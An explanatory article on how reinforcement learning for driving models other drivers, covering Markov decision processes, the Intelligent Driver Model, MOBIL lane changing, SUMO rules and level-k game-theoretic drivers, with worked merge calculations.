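# How reinforcement learning for driving models other drivers: statistical and expert-knowledge approaches

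## Why a learning car needs a model of other drivers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. To apply this to driving, researchers put the program in control of a simulated car, the ego vehicle, and run it through a very large number of short drives. The ego vehicle shares the road with traffic agents, which are the other simulated road users together with the models that move them. Someone has to decide how these agents behave, and that decision matters a great deal because the program learns whatever works against them. For example, it learns to push in if the other drivers always make room, or to sit and wait if they never do.

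To merge safely onto a highway, a learning car has to predict what other drivers will do. Suppose this car, the ego vehicle, is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and has to move into the next lane, 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If neither changes speed, the gap closes in 8 seconds. The driver behind could just avoid a collision by slowing at a steady 0.31 m/s², a small fraction of the braking in an ordinary stop at a red light. The driver could also hold 25 m/s and leave the ego vehicle to speed up, or accelerate at 1 m/s² and close the gap in a little over 5 seconds if the ego vehicle holds its speed. All three are physically possible, so the ego vehicle needs a model of how drivers behave to judge which is most likely.

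### Learning from reward

At each time step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state. In the merge, the state is the positions and speeds of the cars. The program selects an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, and the situation moves to a new state. Training changes the policy, which is the function that maps what a driver observes to an action or to probabilities of actions.

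*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy to merge into slow, dense traffic. Every half second, the policy picks one of seven actions: five small adjustments to the acceleration (one of them zero), a hard brake at 4 m/s², and a release that sets the acceleration back to zero. The reward is +1 for reaching a point 50 m past the merge and −1 for a collision. It has no terms for gaps, courtesy or right of way, so the policy has to learn these from how the other cars react.

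The quantity to maximise is the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the usual definition of this total, the return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Bouton and colleagues set it to 0.95 per half-second step, so a successful merge ten seconds away is worth a little over a third of an immediate one. This discounting is enough to make the policy favor earlier merges without a separate reward for speed.

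Training this way on a public road would be dangerous because the algorithm learns the penalty for a collision by having collisions. It also needs millions of interactions, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. The merging policy took three million steps to train. At half a second per step, that would be more than two weeks of nonstop driving, but the training took about 40 minutes on a computer.

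The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning each action changes the situation the driver faces next. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the loop as two functions. Both take the map and everything that has happened so far, but one moves the ego vehicle and the other moves everybody else. Then the clock advances by one step and both run again. The second function is the model of other drivers. It can't be left out, because even having the other cars drive straight on whatever happens is an assumption about how people drive.

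### Where other drivers enter the mathematics

The standard formal model here is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the ego vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

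Other drivers sit inside $P$. Suppose there are $n$ of them, and that each chooses an action $u_i$ at the same moment, looking at the state but not consulting the others. Then

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{u_1,\dots,u_n} F(s' \mid s, a, u_1,\dots,u_n)\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(u_i \mid s).$$

$F$ is the vehicle physics, which determines where the cars end up given how each driver uses the pedals and steering wheel. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, a review of 200 driver models, that engineers can often model $F$ accurately. Each $\pi_i$ is another driver's policy, which engineers cannot look up in a handbook.

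An example with invented numbers shows how the best action depends on the other driver's likely response. Moving over in front of the faster car earns +1 if its driver brakes or holds speed, and −1 if the driver closes the gap and the cars collide. Waiting for the next gap is worth 0.5. If the probability of closing is $p$, moving over is worth $1 - 2p$ on average, so the ego vehicle should move over when $p$ is below 0.25 and wait when it is above. A simulator with $p$ at 0.1 would therefore train the car to move over, while one with $p$ at 0.4 would train it to wait, even with the same physics, reward and learning algorithm. The training curves might look equally good in both cases.

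*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a less artificial case, in a traffic model learned from recordings. When the model controlled every car at an intersection, it sent the ego vehicle through without slowing. When the ego vehicle was made to follow its recorded path instead, it stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. The paper did not train a policy in this traffic, but it is hard to dispute its conclusion that a policy penalized for collisions would learn there not to stop at yellow lights.

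### Hidden intentions and moving targets

Brown and colleagues separate a driver's physical state (position, orientation, velocity) from an internal state, which includes goals, habits and the driver's own understanding of the road. Sensors measure only the physical state, but $\pi_i$ depends on both, so measurement alone cannot determine it.

Drivers' internal states matter more when neither car has a clear advantage. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) sat nine pairs of people at linked simulators, where each person controlled the speed of one of two cars heading for the same merge point. Neither car had right of way, and they would collide if both kept their speed. In five of the eleven starting arrangements, the same car went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, so the starting positions and speeds decided the order. When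 neither car had a starting advantage, each went first almost equally often.

Recordings from two American highways show a similar pattern. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, compared arrival times at the merge point and found that a vehicle with a clear lead passes first. In the earlier models they draw on, convention, competition or cooperation decides close cases. They count a difference of under one second as a conflict over space. The merge at 20 m/s can easily meet that definition. If the merge point is 100 m ahead, the ego vehicle needs 5.0 seconds to reach it and the faster car, 40 m further back, needs 5.6.

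The partially observable Markov decision process is the usual way to write down such hidden facts. There is still a true state with the Markov property, but the policy receives only an observation, whose probability depends on that state, and it has to work from a belief, meaning a probability for each state that might be the true one. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats merging this way, with some drivers cooperative and others distracted. Bouton and colleagues give each driver a hidden cooperation level between 0 (ignores the merging car) and 1 (yields if the merging car will arrive first), and they simplify the belief to a single number $\theta$, the probability that the driver is fully cooperative. After each observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates it:

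$$\theta' = \frac{\Pr(o \mid \text{yields})\,\theta}{\Pr(o \mid \text{yields})\,\theta + \Pr(o \mid \text{ignores})\,(1-\theta)}.$$

If $\theta$ starts at 0.5 and the other car then slows in a way that is four times as likely from a yielding driver as from a non-yielding one, $\theta$ rises to 0.8.

Bouton and colleagues also tested planners (the parts of a driving system that choose the ego vehicle's path) that lacked such a belief and assumed a single cooperation level. The planner that assumed everyone yields merged fastest. The one that assumed nobody yields was the slowest and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds. Both had collisions in well over 1% of runs. A learned policy that received only positions and speeds collided in 2% of runs, and adding the belief cut that to about 0.6%. The test favored the belief, though, because the update used the same formula that moved the simulated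 drivers, and there is no matching formula for human drivers.

Drivers also respond to the ego vehicle, so predicting what they will do may require accounting for its own behaviour. In that experiment, some gaps were under 2 m and the cars were 4 m long, so a car could merge only by getting another driver to slow down. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles waits for a gap that never opens. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

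Other drivers may also be learning, so their policies may change while the ego vehicle's policy is in training. $P$ then changes too, and the ego vehicle's earlier experience no longer describes how those drivers behave. Rahmani and colleagues list this problem among the main obstacles to training many driving agents at once.

A stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, can model every driver as a player with their own actions and rewards. The next state depends on what all the players do together. Brown and colleagues use a partially observable version, in which each driver gets an incomplete view of the road, updates an internal state and uses it to choose a control action, and then the cars move. They define a driver model as a set of assumptions about these steps, which its designer may never have stated explicitly. In such a game, "the best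 policy" no longer has a plain meaning, because the best policy for the ego vehicle depends on the other drivers' policies, which in turn depend on the ego vehicle's.

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) observed that policy gradient methods, which nudge a policy towards actions that preceded high returns, estimate the gradient correctly on average without any Markov assumption. The method therefore still works if other drivers' actions depend on events from much earlier in the drive. But the average is taken over complete drives, and in simulation those drives include other cars. The theorem does not specify where their behaviour comes from.

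### Behaviour from recordings, behaviour by hand

The statistical approach models other drivers' behaviour with either a probability distribution estimated from recorded traffic or the recording itself. In the second method, called log replay, the traffic agents repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains its policy with log replay because the reward compares the ego vehicle with the recorded human driver, and that comparison would lose its meaning if the surrounding cars behaved differently from the recording.

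In the expert-knowledge approach, a person specifies other drivers' behavior as rules, motives or limits. The best-known example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula that calculates a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

The approaches differ in whether a model's numbers come from recordings, not in whether it uses probabilities. Bouton and colleagues drew each driver's cooperation level at random, but they chose the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 themselves, so their traffic is still expert knowledge. Many systems combine recorded data with expert knowledge. One prediction model that Srinivasan and colleagues examined has a hand-built core that computes physically possible plans for reaching each exit or lane, and parameters that users can tune on data. Developers also use the approaches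 side by side. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests one planner among replayed cars, then among cars that follow the IDM, then among cars that a learned model controls. Self-play, in which copies of the learning policy also drive the other vehicles, needs neither recordings nor a hand-written driver, although someone still has to write the reward.

Recordings of drivers contain habits that no expert thought to write down, but expert rules can still be applied in situations that no one has recorded. Which is more useful depends on the kind of realism one wants.

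### Two senses of realism

Simulated traffic can be realistic in aggregate, with speeds, gaps, and rates of lane changes and collisions close to those on a real road. It can also be realistic in how each driver reacts when the ego vehicle does something new. A policy in training constantly takes new actions, many of them bad, so it depends heavily on the simulated drivers reacting as people would.

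Both rule-based models and models that imitate recordings can match overall traffic patterns without reproducing how individual drivers behave. According to Rahmani and colleagues, rule-based models such as the IDM reproduce important aggregate patterns but struggle to capture the variety of individual drivers, while models that imitate recordings can match the recorded distributions and still respond implausibly when something in the scene changes. A low average error can also hide a missing behaviour. On one of the highways they studied, Srinivasan and colleagues found that human drivers changed lanes more often when a merging car was about to compete for their space. None of the three prediction models they tested reproduced this difference, and the model with the smallest average position error predicted the fewest lane changes.

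Zhang and colleagues measured separately how closely simulated cars follow recorded driving and how often they collide with the ego vehicle. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path in a way that calls for a reaction, and replayed traffic hit it in 83.46% of them. They selected the scenarios to provoke conflict, so this rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Among the learned models, CTG stayed closer to the recordings than MTR, with an average error of 1.9 m against 2.5 m, but its cars caused 0.62 collisions with the ego vehicle per scenario, compared with 0.15 for MTR. The three models closest to the recordings also had the fewest such collisions, though MTR, the furthest from the recordings of all six, had nearly as few.

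Avoiding a collision is still only a weak test of whether a modelled driver responds like a person, and a stricter test is difficult to design. A recording of the merge would show how one driver responded to one approach by the ego vehicle, but not how that driver would have responded if the ego vehicle had moved over two seconds earlier. *ReactDrive* (2026), a system that generates video of traffic reacting to a chosen manoeuvre, addresses this problem by having people compare clips without knowing which system made them. They preferred its reactions in 96.0% of comparisons. This is evidence of what looks plausible to viewers, which may differ from what the driver at 25 m/s would do.

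## Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes

The simplest way to model other drivers is to write a rule by hand. The rule takes the speeds and gaps around a simulated car and returns an acceleration or a decision to change lanes, and the simulator applies it to every car at every time step. Traffic engineers wrote such rules, mostly to understand traffic jams, for decades before anyone used them to train a car by reinforcement learning.

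The rules suit a learning car well because rule-driven cars respond to the ego vehicle, unlike replayed traffic. They also need little computation. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) simulated about 100,000 vehicles in real time on an ordinary workstation of the day. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained a merging policy in about an hour among rule-driven cars, compared with three and a half hours in a simulator that plans a full path for each nearby car. Each number in a rule also has a meaning, such as the space a driver leaves in a standing queue, so an engineer can check or change it. Rahmani and colleagues give this as one reason the main simulators still rely on rules despite the many learned models,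 since safety engineers need traffic they can interpret and predict when they design tests.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM came out of work on jams. Some older formulas made braking proportional to the closing speed, so a driver one metre behind another car at the same speed would not brake at all, and a driver on an empty road had no speed to aim for. Another formula set the speed directly from the gap. It avoided collisions, but Treiber and colleagues calculated that it could require accelerations of around 30 m/s². Their replacement is

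$$\dot v = a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\big], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the closing speed, which is positive when the driver is catching up. The remaining symbols describe the driver.

On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes. The driver then accelerates at $a$ from a standstill, and the acceleration falls to zero as the car reaches the desired speed $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$ controls how late the acceleration drops. Treiber and colleagues set it to 4, so at half the desired speed the driver still uses 94% of the maximum acceleration.

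The last term produces the braking by comparing the desired gap $s^*$ with the actual gap. This ratio is squared, so a driver with half the desired gap brakes four times as hard as one with the full gap. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, which the driver keeps even in a standing queue, a time gap $T$ multiplied by the speed, and an extra distance when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead.

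That last addition looks arbitrary until one puts it into the braking term on its own:

$$a\left(\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}\;s}\right)^{2} = \frac{(v\,\Delta v)^2}{4\,b\,s^2}.$$

When the obstacle is standing still, $\Delta v = v$. A car that brakes steadily then needs a deceleration of $b_k = v^2/2s$ to stop in time, and the expression above equals $b_k^2/b$, where $b$ is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable. The driver therefore brakes more gently than $b_k$ when $b_k$ is below $b$, which makes $b_k$ grow, and harder than $b_k$ when it is above $b$, until it has fallen back to $b$. With $b$ at 2 m/s², a driver at 25 m/s who sees a stopped queue 250 m ahead needs to brake at 1.25 m/s² but brakes at 0.8 m/s². If the queue is 100 m ahead at the same speed, the driver needs 3.1 m/s² but brakes at 4.9 m/s².

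This is why IDM drivers seldom crash. They also have other advantages over people, because the formula includes no reaction time or randomness. They respond instantly to the current gap and speeds, and always respond the same way to the same situation.

### Jams without mistakes

The best evidence for the IDM is that it reproduces long stretches of traffic from few inputs. Treiber and colleagues studied about 100 traffic breakdowns on German motorways and simulated some of them on stretches up to 13 km long. They gave the model only the measured flow and speed at the two ends of each stretch and withheld data from up to eight detectors in between. All the simulated cars were identical. To represent a bottleneck, they changed only the time gap parameter, $T$.

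The simulations qualitatively reproduced the observed patterns, including jams that stay at a bottleneck, stop-and-go waves, and combinations of the two. The simulated jams travelled backwards along the road at about 15 km/h, as real ones do. The waves form even though no simulated driver is careless or distracted, because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe this effect as string instability in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*.

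This is an impressive result for a formula with a handful of parameters, but it concerns aggregate traffic in single-lane simulations. No car in those simulations ever pulled in front of another, which is what the ego vehicle is about to do.

### The merge, calculated

Take the driver at 25 m/s and give them a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². While the ego vehicle is still in its own lane, the driver has an empty road ahead and accelerates at

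$$1.5\left[1-(25/30)^4\right] = 0.8\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Then the ego vehicle moves over at 20 m/s, 40 m ahead, and becomes the leader. The desired gap is now

$$s^* = 2 + 1.5\times 25 + \frac{25\times 5}{2\sqrt{1.5\times 2}} = 2 + 37.5 + 36.1 = 75.6\ \text{m},$$

and the acceleration is

$$\dot v = 1.5\left[1 - 0.48 - \left(\frac{75.6}{40}\right)^2\right] = -4.6\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

So within one time step the driver goes from gentle acceleration to braking at more than twice the comfortable rate. With a gap of 20 m instead of 40 m, the same calculation gives −20.6 m/s². That is about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver, so a simulator has to cap the braking rate.

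Neither situation is an emergency. Steady braking at 0.31 m/s² would avoid a collision from 40 m, and 0.63 m/s² would do it from 20 m. The formula gives much harder braking because this driver's desired gap is 39.5 m even at equal speeds, and the extra distance for closing in is added before squaring. The closing term also contains $v\,\Delta v$, which matches the physics of a stationary obstacle but overstates the danger of one moving away at 20 m/s. The choice of parameters does not explain the hard braking either, since the driver would still brake at 3.9 m/s² with Treiber and colleagues' motorway values (120 km/h, 1.6 s, 0.73 m/s² and 1.67 m/s²) and the same 2 m minimum.

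When a car merges in front of them, drivers tend to brake lightly, tolerate a short gap for a while and let it open slowly. Traffic engineers call this relaxation, and the basic IDM doesn't include it.

The calculation also shows that an IDM driver does not respond to the ego vehicle until that vehicle counts as its leader. If the ego vehicle signalled for ten seconds or edged towards the lane marking, the driver behind would still accelerate at 0.8 m/s². A policy trained in this traffic therefore gets no benefit from signalling its intentions. It also gets no practice in reading other drivers' intentions, because the other cars give no sign of a decision before they act on it.

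### MOBIL: whether to change lanes

The IDM only controls speed, so many simulators add MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes") to handle lane changes. MOBIL evaluates a possible change by the accelerations that the car-following formula would give before and after it. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, the paper that sets out the method, an advantage of this approach is that any anticipation built into the car-following formula, including its response to speed differences, carries over to the lane-changing rule.

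A driver first checks safety. As *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) explains, the new follower, meaning the car that would end up behind in the target lane, must not have to brake harder than a set limit $b_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}.$$

The tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The driver then needs a reason to move. In the notation of *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024), the condition is

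$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o\big) > \Delta a_{th}.$$

The first difference is what the driver $c$ gains. The bracket adds up what the new follower $n$ and the old follower $o$ gain or lose, and the politeness factor $p$ sets how much the driver cares about their gains and losses. The threshold $\Delta a_{th}$ rules out lane changes that bring only a trivial advantage. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes drivers with a positive $p$ as altruistic, those with zero as egoistic and those with a negative $p$ as aggressive. The paper also adds a bias towards one lane, for roads where drivers should keep to one side.

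Suppose a simulated driver replaces the ego vehicle and is travelling at a steady 20 m/s behind a slow car, with the faster car 40 m back in the adjacent lane. Changing lanes would let the driver accelerate at 1.2 m/s², but the faster car, now the new follower, would go from accelerating at 0.8 m/s² to braking at 4.6 m/s², a loss of 5.4 m/s². With no old follower and a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the driver wants to change lanes only if $1.2 - 5.4p > 0.1$, so $p$ must be below about 0.2. If the safety limit on braking is 4 m/s², even a completely selfish driver ($p = 0$) must stay in the lane. The limit would allow the change if there were 2.4 m more space.

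Politeness can also lead a slow driver to move aside for a faster one stuck behind, because the slow driver's rule counts the faster driver's gain as a reason to change lanes. But MOBIL only determines whether to change lanes at a given moment. It does not model preparation, such as speeding up to line up with a gap or persuading another driver to open one.

### Four reasons to change lanes in SUMO

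SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, covers some of that preparation. Erdmann's *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* distinguishes four reasons drivers may change lanes: to stay on their route, to help another driver, to pass a slow car, or to clear the overtaking lane as German law requires.

Route comes first. A change becomes urgent when

$$d - o < v_{\text{look}} \times |n| \times f,$$

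where $d$ is the distance to the end of the usable lane, $o$ a deduction for traffic in the way, $v_{\text{look}}$ the speed the driver expects to be doing, and $n$ the number of lanes to cross. The factor $f$ is 10 for moves to the left and 20 for moves to the right. A car that approaches a highway from the right at 20 m/s, with one lane to cross and no traffic in the way, therefore starts to treat the merge as urgent 200 m before its lane ends.

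At each step, the simulator adds $(v-u)/v$ to a driver's running score for overtaking, where $v$ is the speed the driver could expect in the left lane and $u$ is the speed in the present one. If the left lane is slower, the score halves. The driver tries to move left once the score passes 0.2. A driver who is doing 20 m/s and could do 25 m/s in the left lane passes this threshold on the second step. An equal advantage in the right lane takes eleven steps, because the threshold for moving right is ten times as high. Erdmann chose the uneven thresholds to stop cars from weaving back and forth.

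If another car blocks a change that a driver has to make, SUMO can adjust both cars' speeds. If the follower can open the gap by braking once, SUMO makes it brake just enough to do so. The follower then drives at its safe speed or the requested speed, whichever is lower, so it always complies. The exception is when the car changing lanes will have to let the follower past anyway. If that car is moving left, it slows the follower only slightly, and only if its own speed is above 27 m/s. Without this limit, slow cars on slip roads could bring a motorway to a halt.

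Erdmann compared this model with SUMO's previous one by simulating a day of traffic around the city of Braunschweig, with 650,000 vehicle movements. The number of cars that SUMO had to remove and place elsewhere because they were stuck in the wrong lane fell from 845 to 7. On a simulated 20 km stretch of the A92 motorway, where real detectors had recorded no jams, average waiting time fell from about 17 seconds to almost nothing. Erdmann cautions that smoother traffic is not generally more realistic, since real roads have jams too, but considers these particular jams implausible. At that stage Erdmann had tuned the model by looking for visible failures and had not yet calibrated it against recorded lane use.

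### Where learning cars meet these rules

Much of the traffic in which researchers train or test learned policies follows some version of these rules. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the IDM and MOBIL control the background traffic in highway-env, a lightweight simulator for testing reinforcement learning algorithms. CARLA, which simulates camera images and other sensor data, controls its other cars with a rule-based autopilot and traffic manager.

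SUMO offers the IDM but also an older rule, the Krauss model, in which a driver goes as fast as is safe. Erdmann and Wagner (2025) write the update that SUMO used for a long time as

$$\tilde v = \min\{v + a_{\max}\Delta t,\; v_{\text{safe}},\; v_{\max}\}, \qquad v' = \tilde v - a_{\max}\,\Delta t\,\varepsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ sets how imperfect the driver is. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a highway policy among Krauss drivers. They left all of SUMO's safety mechanisms on for the other cars and turned them off for the ego vehicle, so that any collision had to be the ego vehicle's fault. They also stopped the other drivers from making route-based or cooperative lane changes, because they wanted the ego vehicle to do the manoeuvring.

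The planning benchmark nuPlan starts from recorded traffic in four cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its reactive mode, in which each car begins with its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre line of its lane while the IDM controls its speed. Such a car can slow down behind the ego vehicle but cannot swerve around it or drift within its lane to make room. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded paths without reacting to the ego vehicle, because the benchmark's designers found their behaviour too uncooperative to model easily.

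### Followers who always brake

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the choice between moving over and waiting depended on how likely the other driver was to close the gap. An IDM driver never closes it on purpose once the ego vehicle is in front. A policy trained with such drivers therefore learns that moving over is always better than waiting, and it only has to learn how small a gap is enough.

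The gap can be very small. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes only 5 m ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster. The IDM gives an unrealistic deceleration of over 300 m/s², so suppose the simulator caps it at 4.5 m/s², the usual limit for the other cars in Lin and colleagues' simulations. The follower brakes at once and matches the ego vehicle's speed in 1.1 seconds, closing only 2.8 m of the gap. The simulator records a successful merge. A human driver who took one second to react would close the full 5 m and hit the ego vehicle just as they began to brake.

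A reward as simple as the one Bouton and colleagues used does not discourage this, although some of their drivers did not yield, which limits the damage. Lin and colleagues included a small penalty for making the following car brake. One second of braking at 4.5 m/s² subtracts 0.15, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful merge. They added the penalty as a precaution and do not report what the policy did without it, so including it shows only that they saw the risk.

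SUMO has a more direct version of the problem. An outside program can request a lane change for a car and mark it as urgent, and SUMO then adjusts the speeds of the cars in the way. A policy trained with that setting would learn among drivers who make room whenever it requests an urgent lane change.

The effect may show up in Karnchanachari and colleagues' results. They tested four planners among replayed cars and again among IDM cars. The simplest planner drives straight at constant speed and does not respond to other traffic. It gained the most from the switch to IDM cars, with its score rising from 0.32 to 0.37. A planner that itself uses the IDM rose from 0.73 to 0.76, and the two learned planners each lost 0.01. Karnchanachari and colleagues do not explain the first gain, but an obvious possible cause is that the IDM cars brake for a planner that ignores them. They warn that the IDM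 planner may have an unfair advantage among drivers who follow a similar formula. If so, the advantage seems modest, since that planner also had the highest score among replayed cars.

Road layout can also give a policy unrealistic influence over other cars. Kreidieh and colleagues trained cars to smooth out stop-and-go waves among IDM drivers on a circular road. On a small circle, a disturbance that travels backwards from a car soon reaches the cars ahead of it, so the policy can influence the traffic in front, which it can't do on a real highway.

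### Calibration, noise and richer rules

Proponents usually attribute these faults to particular settings and suggest fitting the settings to recorded traffic. This is fairly practical for car-following. Treiber and colleagues showed that desired speed and time gap determine how much traffic a road carries, while $a$ and $b$ mainly affect how easily jams form, so engineers can adjust road capacity and jam formation almost separately. They can also draw each driver's parameters from a fitted distribution, which makes the simulated traffic partly statistical.

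Lane-changing rules are harder to fit to data because lane changes are rare. The highD recordings of German highways contain about 5,600 among 110,000 vehicles, according to Rahmani and colleagues. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) used standard values from the literature for MOBIL instead of fitting it to these recordings, because there were too few lane changes and because MOBIL relies on a car-following model, so errors in the two would have compounded. The parameters for lane changes, the manoeuvre that matters most in a merge, may therefore come from convention.

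How much added noise helps depends on the kind of noise. In the Krauss update above, the random term can only reduce the speed, so an "imperfect" driver in SUMO dawdles but never exceeds the model's safe speed. Without extra safety rules, the policy of Makantasis and colleagues collided in 2% of runs among perfect drivers and in 3% or 4% among imperfect ones, a difference of one or two collisions in 100 runs per condition. Kreidieh and colleagues instead added noise that could raise or lower the IDM's acceleration. They also made cars appear at random in the middle of gaps, at the average speed of traffic, to imitate drivers cutting in. Even this rough imitation made the learned behaviour transfer much better to a simulated multi-lane highway.

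Varying the drivers has a larger effect. Lin and colleagues gave every simulated car its own time gap, top speed, acceleration limits and tendency to change lanes. A merging policy trained among identical drivers avoided collisions in 98.5% of runs among them, but in only 56% among the varied drivers. A policy trained among varied drivers avoided collisions with them in 99.3% of runs. Top speed mattered most. When the researchers varied everything else in training but kept top speed fixed, success fell to 65%. These results are a strong argument against training with a single type of driver. They also suggest that the first policy had learned the behavior that one formula produces with one set of numbers.

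Still, this kind of variety changes how hard drivers brake, but not whether they brake. Lin and colleagues varied the time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 s. Over that range, the follower in the 40 m merge would brake at 1.6 to 4.6 m/s², and no value would make that driver speed up to keep the ego vehicle out.

Even hand-written rules can be hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues varied SUMO's "assertiveness" setting, among others, and wrote that lower values make a driver accept smaller gaps. The documentation of SMARTS, another driving simulator, which tries to match SUMO's definition, describes the opposite. The simulator divides the required gap by the setting, so a driver with a value of 5 accepts a fifth of the normal gap.

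The remaining reply is to write better rules. An engineer who knows about relaxation can add it, and can also write drivers who refuse to yield. These rules can take a lot of code. Erdmann's 2014 slides give 250 lines for car-following in the SUMO simulator and 1,620 for lane-changing. Adding rules also makes their combined effects harder to predict. Erdmann found that traffic sometimes flowed better when a driver trying to help a blocked car moved towards it instead of away, but could not explain why.

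## Drivers modelled as reasoners with hand-chosen motives

A designer can also specify what drivers want and how far ahead they reason about one another, and have a program work out what they do. A driver modelled this way brakes behind a merging car because it rates a collision as worse than lost time, whereas an IDM driver brakes because its formula has a braking term. The reasoning driver may also speed up if the merging car seems likely to give way. This approach still relies on expert knowledge, but the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each situation.

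People seem to reason about each other when they merge. According to Rahmani and colleagues, Kita's model, which treats highway merging as a game, explains human merging better than a fixed minimum gap does. Because each driver's best policy depends on everyone else's, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. According to *ReWAM* (2026), computing an equilibrium generally takes too long for a car in traffic. The driving system it describes avoids this problem by limiting how deeply each driver reasons. A merge can also have two equilibria, because either car could go first.

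### Level-k reasoning

The usual way to limit the reasoning comes from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule and does not consider what others might do. A level-1 driver responds as well as possible to traffic in which everyone else is level-0, a level-2 driver does the same for level-1 traffic, and so on. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, write this as

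$$\pi^{k} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; u\big(\pi \mid \text{all other drivers follow } \pi^{k-1}\big),$$

where $u$ is the driver's expected return.

Reinforcement learning computes one level at a time. The designer writes the level-0 rule, gives it to every car except the ego vehicle, and trains the ego vehicle in that traffic to get the level-1 policy. The designer then copies this policy into all the other cars and trains a new ego vehicle among them to get the level-2 policy. The other drivers' policies stay fixed during each round of training, so they are part of the transition function $P$, which doesn't shift during training as it would if several drivers learned at once.

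In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) trained such drivers on a simulated three-lane highway. Their level-0 drivers brake when the car ahead is too close and never change lanes. Level-1 drivers learned to move around them. Level-2 drivers trained among cars that change lanes. In one run, a level-2 driver held a steady speed because a nearby car might pull out, whereas a level-1 driver would have accelerated.

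They also used these drivers to test a simple planner that assumes every other car will keep its speed and lane. In level-0 traffic, no car entered the safety zone around the ego vehicle. In traffic of 20 cars with a mix of all three levels, a car entered it in 31.8% of 200-second runs, and tuning the planner reduced this only to 27.5%. The other drivers may have caused some of these incidents, but their own incident rates were small by comparison. A planner can therefore look safe simply because the simulated drivers around it never do anything unexpected.

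### Four motives and 4,003 recorded drivers

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, compared level-k drivers with recordings of real ones. They gave every simulated driver the same four motives:

$$R = w_1 c + w_2 s + w_3 d + w_4 e.$$

- $c$ is −1 if the driver crashes or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise.
- $s$ rewards speed. It rises from −0.5 at a standstill to 0.5 at the speed limit of 24.59 m/s (55 mph).
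- $d$ rewards distance. It is −1 if the car ahead is closer than 11 m, 0 between 11 and 27 m, and 1 beyond that.
- $e$ penalises effort. Holding speed costs nothing, ordinary acceleration or braking costs 0.25, hard acceleration or braking 0.5, and a lane change 1.

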